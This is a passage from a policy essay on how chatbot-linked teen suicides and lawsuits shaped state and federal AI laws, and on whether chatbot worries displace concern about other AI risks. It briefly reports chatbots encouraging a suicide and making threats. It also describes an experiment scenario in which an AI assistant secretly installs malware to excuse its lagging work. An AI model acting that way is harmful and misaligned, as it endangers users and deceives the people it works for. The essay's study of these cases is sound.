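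These studies are about the public. For legislatures, the more useful idea is the focusing event, a sudden and fairly rare harm that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. In a 1997 book, Thomas Birkland used news coverage and testimony to Congress to compare what happened after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a classic case, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

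Not all disasters have this effect. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more focused policy debate than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. A focusing event creates a chance to pass a law, but someone has to be in a position to use it.

The chatbot deaths only partly fit the definition. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024, but most people heard about it eight months later, when Garcia sued Character.AI. The lawsuit, which quoted his conversations with the chatbot, drew more attention than the death itself.

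### From a lawsuit to a statute

California's SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, is the clearest example of a chatbot case leading to a law. His office named the case in a press release, repeating the lawsuit's allegation that the chatbot encouraged Setzer to "come home" seconds before he killed himself. The table shows the bill's main stages in 2025, with times from CalMatters' *SB 243* and votes from LegiScan's *CA SB243* and FastDemocracy.

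| Date | Stage | Vote | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 April** | Senate Judiciary Committee | Passed | 29 minutes |
| **30 April** | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 | 13 minutes |
| **3 June** | Full Senate | 28–5 | 9 minutes |
| **8 July** | Assembly Privacy Committee | 11–1 | 23 minutes |
| **15 July** | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | 19 minutes |
| **10 September** | Full Assembly | 59–1 | 4 minutes |
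| **11 September** | Senate, on the amended bill | 33–3 | 4 minutes |

Garcia travelled from Florida to speak to the Assembly's privacy committee, according to *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*. On 26 August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. In a letter to colleagues dated the next day, Senator Padilla's office (2025) used the deaths of Raine and Garcia's son to argue for the bill.

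The Senate passed the bill 28–5 in June and 33–3 in September. The second lawsuit, the Raine case, may have increased support by acting as another focusing event, but the Assembly had also amended the bill between the two votes. The case can't explain why the bill existed, because the Senate first passed it before the public knew about Adam Raine.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to:

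- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them every three hours;
- keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services;
- take measures against sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors;
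- report to the state every year, starting in July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of the duties began on 1 January 2026, and the law exempts chatbots for customer service and technical support.

This is good evidence that the episode steered the law. The legislator named the episode, the victim's mother testified, and the law's duties match the lawsuit's account of what went wrong: a companion app, a child, sexual conversations and talk of suicide. The match is imperfect, because software that looks for explicit references to suicide could let the words "come home" through. Garcia said after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide, but a required protocol can't guarantee that.

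The bill also lost one part before it became law. Padilla's August letter still listed preventing "addictive engagement patterns" among the bill's purposes, but the enacted law does not require this. The remaining duties mostly concern what a chatbot says in a particular conversation, not dependence that builds up over months.

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill the same year, the LEAD for Kids Act, and its backers then turned it into a ballot initiative, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The two deaths helped get a chatbot law passed, but campaigners did not get everything they asked for.

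### How many chatbot laws are there?

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation that studies data policy, counted five states that passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. In early 2026 it was tracking 98 more bills in 34 states, according to the Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Democrats had introduced 53% of them and Republicans 46%. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed about 126 bills in 37 states.

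The number of new laws is less clear. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, but it names only eleven, and two of these, California and New York, had already passed laws in 2025. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the same eleven states as the total by June. That leaves nine new states in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. With the five from 2025, the total is 14. Hawaii's legislature had also sent a bill to its governor, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

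All of the companion chatbot laws require reminders that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Georgia and Washington extend that procedure to eating disorders. Most of the states also forbid chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in minors, so the newer laws cover some of the slow harm that California's first law left out.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the 2026 bills closely follow the lawsuits, which numbered 13 at the time. Families complained that chatbots imitated human affection to keep children talking and lacked age checks, and legislators wrote bills against both. The same child-safety groups may advise both lawyers and legislators, which could explain some of the similarity. Some chatbot laws have little to do with the deaths. Maine's 2025 law, for example, required only that businesses tell consumers when they are talking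 to AI.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has paid chatbots a lot of attention, with less to show for it than the states have.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| **GUARD Act** | Ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that solicit minors to harm themselves | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 on 30 April 2026 |
| **KIDS Act** | Make chatbots disclose that they are AI, along with many rules for other online services | Passed the House 267–117 on 29 June 2026 |
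| **CHATBOT Act** | Create "family accounts" through which parents manage a child's use of chatbots | Passed the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously on 5 August 2026 |

Parents were again present when a Senate committee voted on the GUARD Act. National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) names Megan Garcia, Matt and Maria Raine and Mandi Furniss among those who watched.

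The two chambers disagree about more than chatbots. Leading senators want platforms to have a legal duty to design their products with children's safety in mind, which the House left out (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Many Senate Republicans also want the package to override state AI laws. In June, the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee tried another route and proposed adding child-safety measures to the annual defence bill (Axios, *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). In mid-September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) still described Congress as more willing to regulate AI but said it might take a long time.

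A focusing event can thus put a subject on the agenda without settling what the law should be. Congress did act quickly on a different conspicuous harm, passing the Take It Down Act in 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

### The transcripts that led to no law

The most famous chatbot outputs did not lead to laws, so being quotable is not enough to steer lawmakers. Millions of people could read Tay's tweets in 2016 and Sydney's threats in 2023, but the Future of Privacy Forum dates legislators' interest in chatbots to 2025. The common duties in the laws that followed concern disclosure, self-harm, sexual content and dependence, and none of them would have stopped Grok from praising Hitler.

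American free-speech law is part of the reason, because courts would probably strike down a ban on offensive political statements. But the pattern also suggests that legislators responded more to the deaths of children and to their parents than to memorable quotations. The transcripts mattered because Garcia and the Raines could show them as evidence to a court, a reporter or a committee.

This narrows the claim that chatbot incidents steered lawmakers. The incidents influenced legislation when there was a transcript, a sympathetic victim and someone who could campaign for years.

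### What else did the same legislatures work on?

A large number of chatbot bills doesn't prove that lawmakers neglected other AI failures. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, provide the best available comparison in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, which they wrote early in the 2026 sessions. They claim in a heading that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols", but their own figures only partly support this. The table combines these figures with later counts of chatbot bills and laws.

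| Subject | Bills in the 2026 state sessions | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots** | More than 60 in 30 states early in the year, about 126 in 37 states by the later count | 14 states by June 2026 |
| **Automated decisions** | Under consideration in at least a dozen states, with 12 bills in eight states that would create a right to appeal | Many privacy laws let people opt out of such decisions or question them, but none yet had the new right to appeal |
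| **The most advanced ("frontier") models** | Under consideration in at least a dozen states | California and New York, both in 2025 |
| **Prices that an algorithm sets for each customer** | Under consideration in at least a dozen states | New York, in 2025 |

Chatbots were the subject of the most bills by a wide margin. Comparing 60 with 12 exaggerates that margin, though, because 60 is the total for all chatbot bills, while 12 is the total for only one type of rule on automated decisions.

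Chatbot bills were also a minority of all AI bills. In 2025 legislators introduced 589 AI bills that applied to the private sector, and 2026 was on course for more. Even the higher count of 126 chatbot bills would be about a fifth of the 2025 total. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), governors signed 19 AI bills in the first three months of 2026, on subjects including health care, education and chatbots.

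The figures on pricing fit the thesis least well. When a shop's software charges someone more because of their browsing history, the customer sees an ordinary price and can't compare it with anyone else's. Yet Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe individual pricing as probably the fastest-growing subject of state AI legislation. The subject may attract legislators because everybody buys things and resents paying more than a neighbour. Apparently, a failure can be invisible in each case and still be a popular subject for a bill, as long as voters understand the general idea.

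*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report (Levy, 2026), similarly says that the newer state bills often deal with AI that Americans encounter without knowing it, such as in decisions by employers.

Bills on automated decisions have had particular trouble getting past governors. Levy reports that governors vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills, including some that would have held developers responsible for biased systems, because they thought the bills would burden the industry too much. Colorado did pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but its future was uncertain in early 2026. By June the state also had a companion chatbot law. In these cases legislators had noticed the less visible failures and tried to regulate them. The obstacle was opposition to the regulation, and a lack of public attention may have made that opposition easier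 to sustain.

Lawmakers acted on recommender systems before the chatbot lawsuits. In 2024, New York and California both passed laws restricting "addictive" feeds for minors. The federal bills now cover both social media and chatbots, and the House committee's version called for new studies of how social media algorithms affect mental health, according to Hooper Lundy's *Congress Working on Kids’ Online Safety Legislation with AI Implications*.

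Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's five trends don't include agents. This fits the thesis that chatbot failures draw attention away from less visible ones, but the timing offers a simpler explanation. Most legislatures had finished their main sessions before the Hugging Face intrusion became public in July, and the federal government began to respond to agents' errors within months of the intrusion.

### Laws that no transcript prompted

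Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, on 29 September 2025, two weeks before SB 243. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain that the law concerns outcomes such as the release of weapons of mass destruction, or an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

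No AI incident on that scale had happened, so SB 53 can't have been a response to one. It grew out of an argument among experts. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, then asked a group of researchers for advice. SB 53 drew on their report. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

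Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah then considered bills on catastrophic risk. The bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also required developers to publish a plan for protecting children. The Illinois bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act (Axios, *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails*, 2026). The sponsors may have hoped that worry about children and chatbots would help pass rules on more remote dangers. If so, concern about chatbots was helping other AI legislation rather than drawing attention away from it. But lawmakers negotiating a combined bill could drop the provisions on catastrophic risk, which are harder to pass.

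Of the lawmakers who acted without a chatbot incident to prompt them, those in the European Union went furthest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The original proposal concentrated on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, where errors look like routine refusals. For chatbots, it required only that people be told they were talking to a machine. Lawmakers added most of the rules for general-purpose models later, as ChatGPT and its competitors spread.

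The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020, covers recommender systems. The largest platforms have to assess the risks their ranking poses to society and offer users at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Neither this law nor the AI Act shows that Europeans are immune to scandals. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules after companies complained about the burden, and few people would have noticed the delay.

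### Other explanations for the chatbot laws

Child protection was winning votes before anyone sued a chatbot company. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which was mainly about social media, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, three months before Garcia's lawsuit. Legislators who wanted to protect children online already had allies, arguments and draft text that they could use for chatbot bills. On this account, the lawsuits gave an existing campaign a new subject. This explains well why Democrats and Republicans introduced nearly equal numbers of bills, and why so many of the bills concentrate on minors even though most of the cases of delusion and dependence in the news involve adults. It explains less well why so many chatbot bills appeared in 2025 and 2026 rather than earlier.

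Chatbot rules are also simple to adopt. A legislator can copy another state's disclosure rule and crisis procedure, and a company can comply by adding a notice and a telephone number. A right to appeal an automated decision is harder to set up because it requires a human reviewer, a deadline and a definition of which decisions count. Legislators copy other AI laws too, though, and one Massachusetts bill reproduces California's frontier law. Chatbots are also hard to define. The Future of Privacy Forum found eleven different approaches, and a loose definition can include a maths tutor or an airline's help desk.

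Companies may prefer narrow rules to broad ones. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot bills to exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes closely related bills in six states that protect children only if the company has a certain degree of knowledge that the user is a minor, a condition some safety advocates call a loophole. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* asks for a federal law on how chatbots deal with minors and with questions about self-harm.

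However, industry doesn't always favour chatbot rules over other AI rules. Google also supports a special regulator for frontier AI but would leave more familiar harms mostly to existing law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*. That position would suit a company that can afford to meet demanding safety standards but doesn't want new liability when customers use its software to screen job applicants. Companies have also fought the stricter chatbot bills. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads the GUARD Act, told Fox News (2026) that industry had lobbied hard against it until the last minute.

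Federal pressure may have pushed states in the same direction. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them, but not child-safety laws. This gave state legislators a reason to choose a bill on children's chatbots over one on biased hiring software. The pressure had limits, since Levy found that states still regulated employers' AI and catastrophic risk.

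By June 2026, the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people, and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Such a deal could remove some less popular state rules on other AI failures in exchange for popular rules for children. The House package did not override state laws, so this exchange had not happened when the bill went to the Senate.

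These explanations can all be partly true, and the number of bills alone can't show how much each one matters. A better test would compare two topics that are alike except for the transcripts. AI toys might be a suitable comparison with chatbots, because they also involve children, draw support from both parties and need similarly simple rules, but have produced no death as famous as Setzer's. If states regulated toys as eagerly as chatbots, the lawsuits would look less important. The Senate Commerce Committee has already passed an AI toy bill alongside the CHATBOT Act, according to Senator Curtis's office (2026), which gives some support to the view that child protection is the main reason for the chatbot bills.

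### Are the laws a panic?

The harshest critics of the chatbot laws object to the laws themselves, rather than complaining that legislators are ignoring loan models. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and thinks legislators are reusing age checks and bans that have already failed for social media.

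The report is more moderate than the word "panic" suggests. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules, and recommends several, including standards for conversations where a child expresses suicidal thoughts. The disagreement is mostly about means. Ambrose would let parents mark a child's account once, when setting up a device, and have every app apply that setting. This would avoid collecting identity documents from everyone, but it depends on parents knowing about the setting and using it.

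Ambrose also tells legislators not to make a scapegoat of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that flattery can change people's judgement, which makes that advice harder to accept, though they did not test how flattery affects a child in crisis.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, thinks the federal bills are poorly targeted. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that Congress would decide for every family how teenagers may use AI. EFF points out that no law requires a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission before borrowing a library book or reading a newspaper online. It also predicts that companies will check everyone's age, even though the CHATBOT Act does not formally require it, because their duties depend on knowing who is a minor.

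EFF's criticism of the GUARD Act had some effect. The original bill could have applied to nearly every chatbot, including one that helps a teenager with a faulty order. After complaints, legislators narrowed it to AI companions that simulate emotional relationships. EFF still opposes the bill because of its age checks. Those checks create a risk that could easily go unnoticed, because a database of identity documents does no visible harm until someone steals it.

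Families and sponsors reply that companies have already had the chance to act voluntarily. In Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), parents accuse technology companies of putting profit ahead of children's safety. Before the first committee vote on SB 243, Padilla said children "cannot be used as guinea pigs" to test new products, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*.

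Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reports that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers shortly after the Raines sued. Opponents of regulation can take this as a sign that publicity and lawsuits change companies' behaviour without a new law, but the Raines can answer that the features came after their son had died.

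## Does concern about chatbots reduce concern about other AI risks?

Showing that concern about chatbots diverts attention from other AI risks requires evidence that those risks lost attention, money or time they would otherwise have had. The parents who campaigned for chatbot laws didn't ask legislators to care less about scoring models or AI agents, and it isn't obvious that any legislator came to care less about them.

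People who learn about a chatbot's failure may worry less about other AI systems because chatbots now seem to be the real problem. They may instead worry more because the failure makes them suspicious of AI in general, an effect called reinforcement. Or their other worries may not change. The answer may also depend on which resource is assumed to be scarce.

| What may be scarce | Is the total fixed? | Example of diversion |
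|---|---|---|
| **A person's worry** | Unclear | Someone reads about a chatbot death and then finds automated loan decisions less worrying |
| **News space** | Roughly, on any one day | An editor drops a story about a benefits algorithm to make room for a chatbot scandal |
| **Legislative time** | Mostly, within a session | A committee postpones a bill on hiring software to hear one on chatbots |
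| **Research money and staff** | In the short run | A safety team moves two people from testing agents to testing chatbot replies |

Researchers have mostly studied worry, which surveys can measure cheaply. It is also the resource whose limit is least certain.

### The finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so a new worry reduces the others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Credible Threat*, a comparison of how people perceive coronavirus and climate change, also calls it a "worry budget". Early support came from the 2008 recession, when Weber and another psychologist, Lorraine Whitmarsh, found that economic trouble seemed to displace concern about the climate.

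The Covid pandemic was a harder test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within weeks. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change about as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was a bigger future threat to the world than Covid, while 33% thought the opposite.

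But people talked about the climate much less. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who see the two threats as related might worry about both, but this did not fully explain the result. Sisco (2020), an early summary of the research, reports the same pattern for terrorism, which has little to do with Covid.

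Attention may therefore be limited even if worry isn't. A chatbot scandal could stop people from talking about AI agents for a month without reducing the worry about agents that they report in polls.

These studies are a limited guide to AI. Climate protests and Australian wildfires in the same period as the pandemic may have kept concern about climate change high. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Few people have worried about scoring models for long, and a newer concern may be easier to displace.

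Other evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. Feeling personally at risk may matter too. Among 434 Americans surveyed in February 2021, those who considered Covid severe were more concerned about climate change, but those who thought they were likely to catch it were less concerned. If AI is similar, a chatbot scandal would be most likely to displace other worries among parents whose children use chatbots.

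### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

The nearest experiment on AI tests a different pair of risks. Critics of warnings about human extinction have long argued that such warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024 and followed the same basic procedure:

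1. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate risks, or about its benefits. The control group read no headlines.
2. The headlines came from real news stories. ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.
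3. Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. A "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. A "likelihood" question asked whether it would happen within ten years, and an "impact" question asked how significant it would be if it did. Only the third experiment used all three questions.

The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If people had a limited amount of worry, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table shows how the immediate-risk ratings differed from the control group's.

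| Experiment | Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| **Second** | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| **Second** | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| **Third** | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| **Third** | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Third** | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
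| **Third** | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will seem to succeed by luck, so they adjusted their p-values.

Only the first row passes that threshold, and it shows more concern about immediate risks. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment narrowly misses it. A drop there would make sense, because a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect did not recur in the third experiment, where the published figures imply that the true effect on impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points out of ten, so it could have been a small drop but not a large one.

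Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments don't settle whether concern about chatbots reduces concern about other AI risks. Extinction is a remote prospect, so worry about it may not compete with worry about losing one's job. A chatbot that encourages a child's suicide is a present harm, and concern about it might compete more directly with concern about other present harms. Participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas people can follow a lawsuit over a teenager's death for months.

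The experiments also measured private attitudes, not what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

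### Why one AI's failure may count against others

Concern about chatbots could reinforce concern about other AI risks, because a chatbot's failure may suggest that AI companies release products before they understand them. Similarly, someone who learns that a car has faulty brakes does not worry less about its steering, because the fault suggests that the manufacturer was careless.

Several experiments support part of this argument. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave people a news story about the home-care cuts in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

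Longoni and colleagues explain that people see algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are. In a later experiment, telling participants that the algorithms had little in common removed the effect. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also finds that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones, but attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and doesn't learn from its mistakes.

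In the Arkansas experiment, both algorithms did the same job. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether suspicion also spreads to AIs in general. They told 684 people about an AI or human assistant named Ezal, who either worked normally or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The misconduct made participants think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human.

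This is close to the effect that reinforcement requires, but Ezal's offence was an action, not something it said to a user. Manoli and colleagues also asked how morally AIs behave, and someone who distrusts the character of AIs may not worry about a mortgage model because they may not think of it as having a character.

Suspicion of chatbots may also spread only to some other kinds of AI. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023 in which some of the 220 participants had a short, ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Those participants became less afraid of the chatbot and of familiar uses of AI such as medicine, but not of more abstract or speculative uses. If frightening conversations work the same way, they might raise concern about an AI doctor but not about ranking systems.

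A story about one harm doesn't necessarily narrow people's thinking to that harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people named possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. Without a story, the answers were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over five types. The equivalent number was about eight with stories, and 13 with stories and an interactive discussion. However, these stories were meant to stimulate the imagination, while a news report about a death draws attention to one particular danger.

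Surveys also find that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that among people who see AI as a risk, concerns about different subjects are tightly connected. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because anxious people may worry about everything.

Even if concern about chatbots makes people more concerned about other AI risks, it may not lead to political action on those risks. Opponents of regulation can treat the weakest concern as typical, so they could use a famous but silly chatbot reply to make all AI risks look silly. A successful chatbot law could also reassure voters that the government has dealt with AI, even though the law does nothing about hiring software.

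### What happened to money and attention in 2023?

The earlier dispute over extinction risk offers some evidence about institutions. In spring 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and leading researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Critics warned that these appeals would draw money and legislators' attention away from harms such as bias. If they were right, organisations working on those harms should have found it harder to raise money afterwards.

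The grants that followed show little sign of this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group focused on current harms. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for similar work.

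Interest in these harms did not collapse either. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased, and several prominent critics of current AI harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. Copyright was a possible exception. Searches for it grew overall, but they were lower when interest in extinction was higher, after adjusting for general interest in AI.

Policy was more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four discussions about risks were on topics related to catastrophe. The organisers argued that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

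None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI generally, and groups working on bias might have grown even faster if extinction had stayed out of the news. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so any effect on funding could have appeared later.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into claims that need separate evidence. The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI requires evidence that investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the extra investment made present harms harder to address. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused much of the worry about extinction. Anyone who blames chatbot scandals for the neglect of scoring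 models needs similar evidence at each step.

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. In his view, warnings about extinction had not distracted individuals or the coalitions that influence policy, and campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from one another despite being reluctant to cooperate. This is compatible with his complaint that policymakers concentrate on generative AI, since their attention can be uneven without having been drawn away from anything else.

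### Committee hours and staff are limited

Legislators could worry about every AI risk at once and still run out of time to act on them, because a committee hears one bill at a time. This is the best reply to the evidence against a finite pool of worry.

California's chatbot law, SB 243, took up 101 minutes of committee hearings and floor debates, which is not much for a law on a new subject. That figure excludes drafting, negotiating and advising members, which probably took far longer. The national total is also far larger, because legislators in dozens of other states have introduced chatbot bills.

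To show diversion, researchers would have to find out what legislators would have done with the time they spent on chatbots. Some states limit how many bills a member can introduce. If members there dropped planned bills on automated decisions to make room for chatbot bills, that would be good evidence of a trade-off. If they dropped bills on an unrelated subject, such as fishing licences, AI as a whole would have gained attention. Drafting requests and interviews with staff could help show which bills were dropped. For safety teams at AI companies, the equivalent evidence would be internal records of what each person worked on.

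Limited time can also lead legislators to combine subjects, as in the bills that covered both catastrophic risk and child protection. Worry about chatbots may also protect other AI laws. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and that Republicans tried again in December and failed. A senator who opposed the moratorium to save chatbot laws would also have helped save state laws on hiring software. We can't tell from the vote how many senators had chatbots in mind, and it took place before the Raines sued.

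### Did the chatbot cases raise support for regulating AI?

The best series of polls measures concern about AI rather than support for regulating it. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the results alongside the chatbot episodes that preceded them.

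| Survey | More concerned than excited | Major chatbot episodes since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 37% | |
| **2022** | 38% | |
| **2023** | 52% | Sydney |
| **August 2024** | 51% | |
| **June 2025** | 50% | Garcia's lawsuit |
| **June 2026** | 52% | "MechaHitler", the Raines' lawsuit |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. Sydney may have contributed, but so may ChatGPT's rapid spread and the warnings about extinction. Concern barely changed after the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the latest increase could be due to chance.

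These results suggest that the deaths did not make many more Americans concerned about AI overall, though people who were already concerned may have become more so. Pew Research Center also reports that worry about job losses is rising, when we would expect it to fall if concern about chatbots were displacing it.

By contrast, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides involving AI became prominent in late August 2025. They hope that campaigns about children and jobs can create demand for measures against AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones. The timing supports a link between these stories and interest in regulation. But people who search for regulation don't necessarily support it, and many may have wanted to know only about rules for chatbots.

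Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of several messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. These results can help a campaigner choose a slogan, but they can't show whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another, because with this method one theme can score higher only if another scores lower.

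The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* describes another forced choice, in which voters said whether Congress should prioritize protecting children from AI or preventing states from passing AI laws that could burden companies. This sets concern for children against the interests of industry, so it doesn't compare concern about different AI risks.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) provides better evidence that one kind of AI misuse can increase support for broad regulation. In one experiment, 1,985 Americans read about either deceptive or more ordinary uses of AI by political campaigns, or read nothing. Learning about the deceptive uses increased support for stricter regulation, and even for a ban on AI development. In another experiment, parties that used AI deceptively did not become significantly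 less popular. People seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians.

A chatbot scandal might have a similar effect, but it could also direct people's anger at a single company. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which majorities across party lines said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Measuring how a chatbot case affected that view would also require answers to the same question from before the case became known.

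### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people a harmful chatbot transcript and then measured their concern about agents, feeds or automated decisions. It would not be difficult to run:

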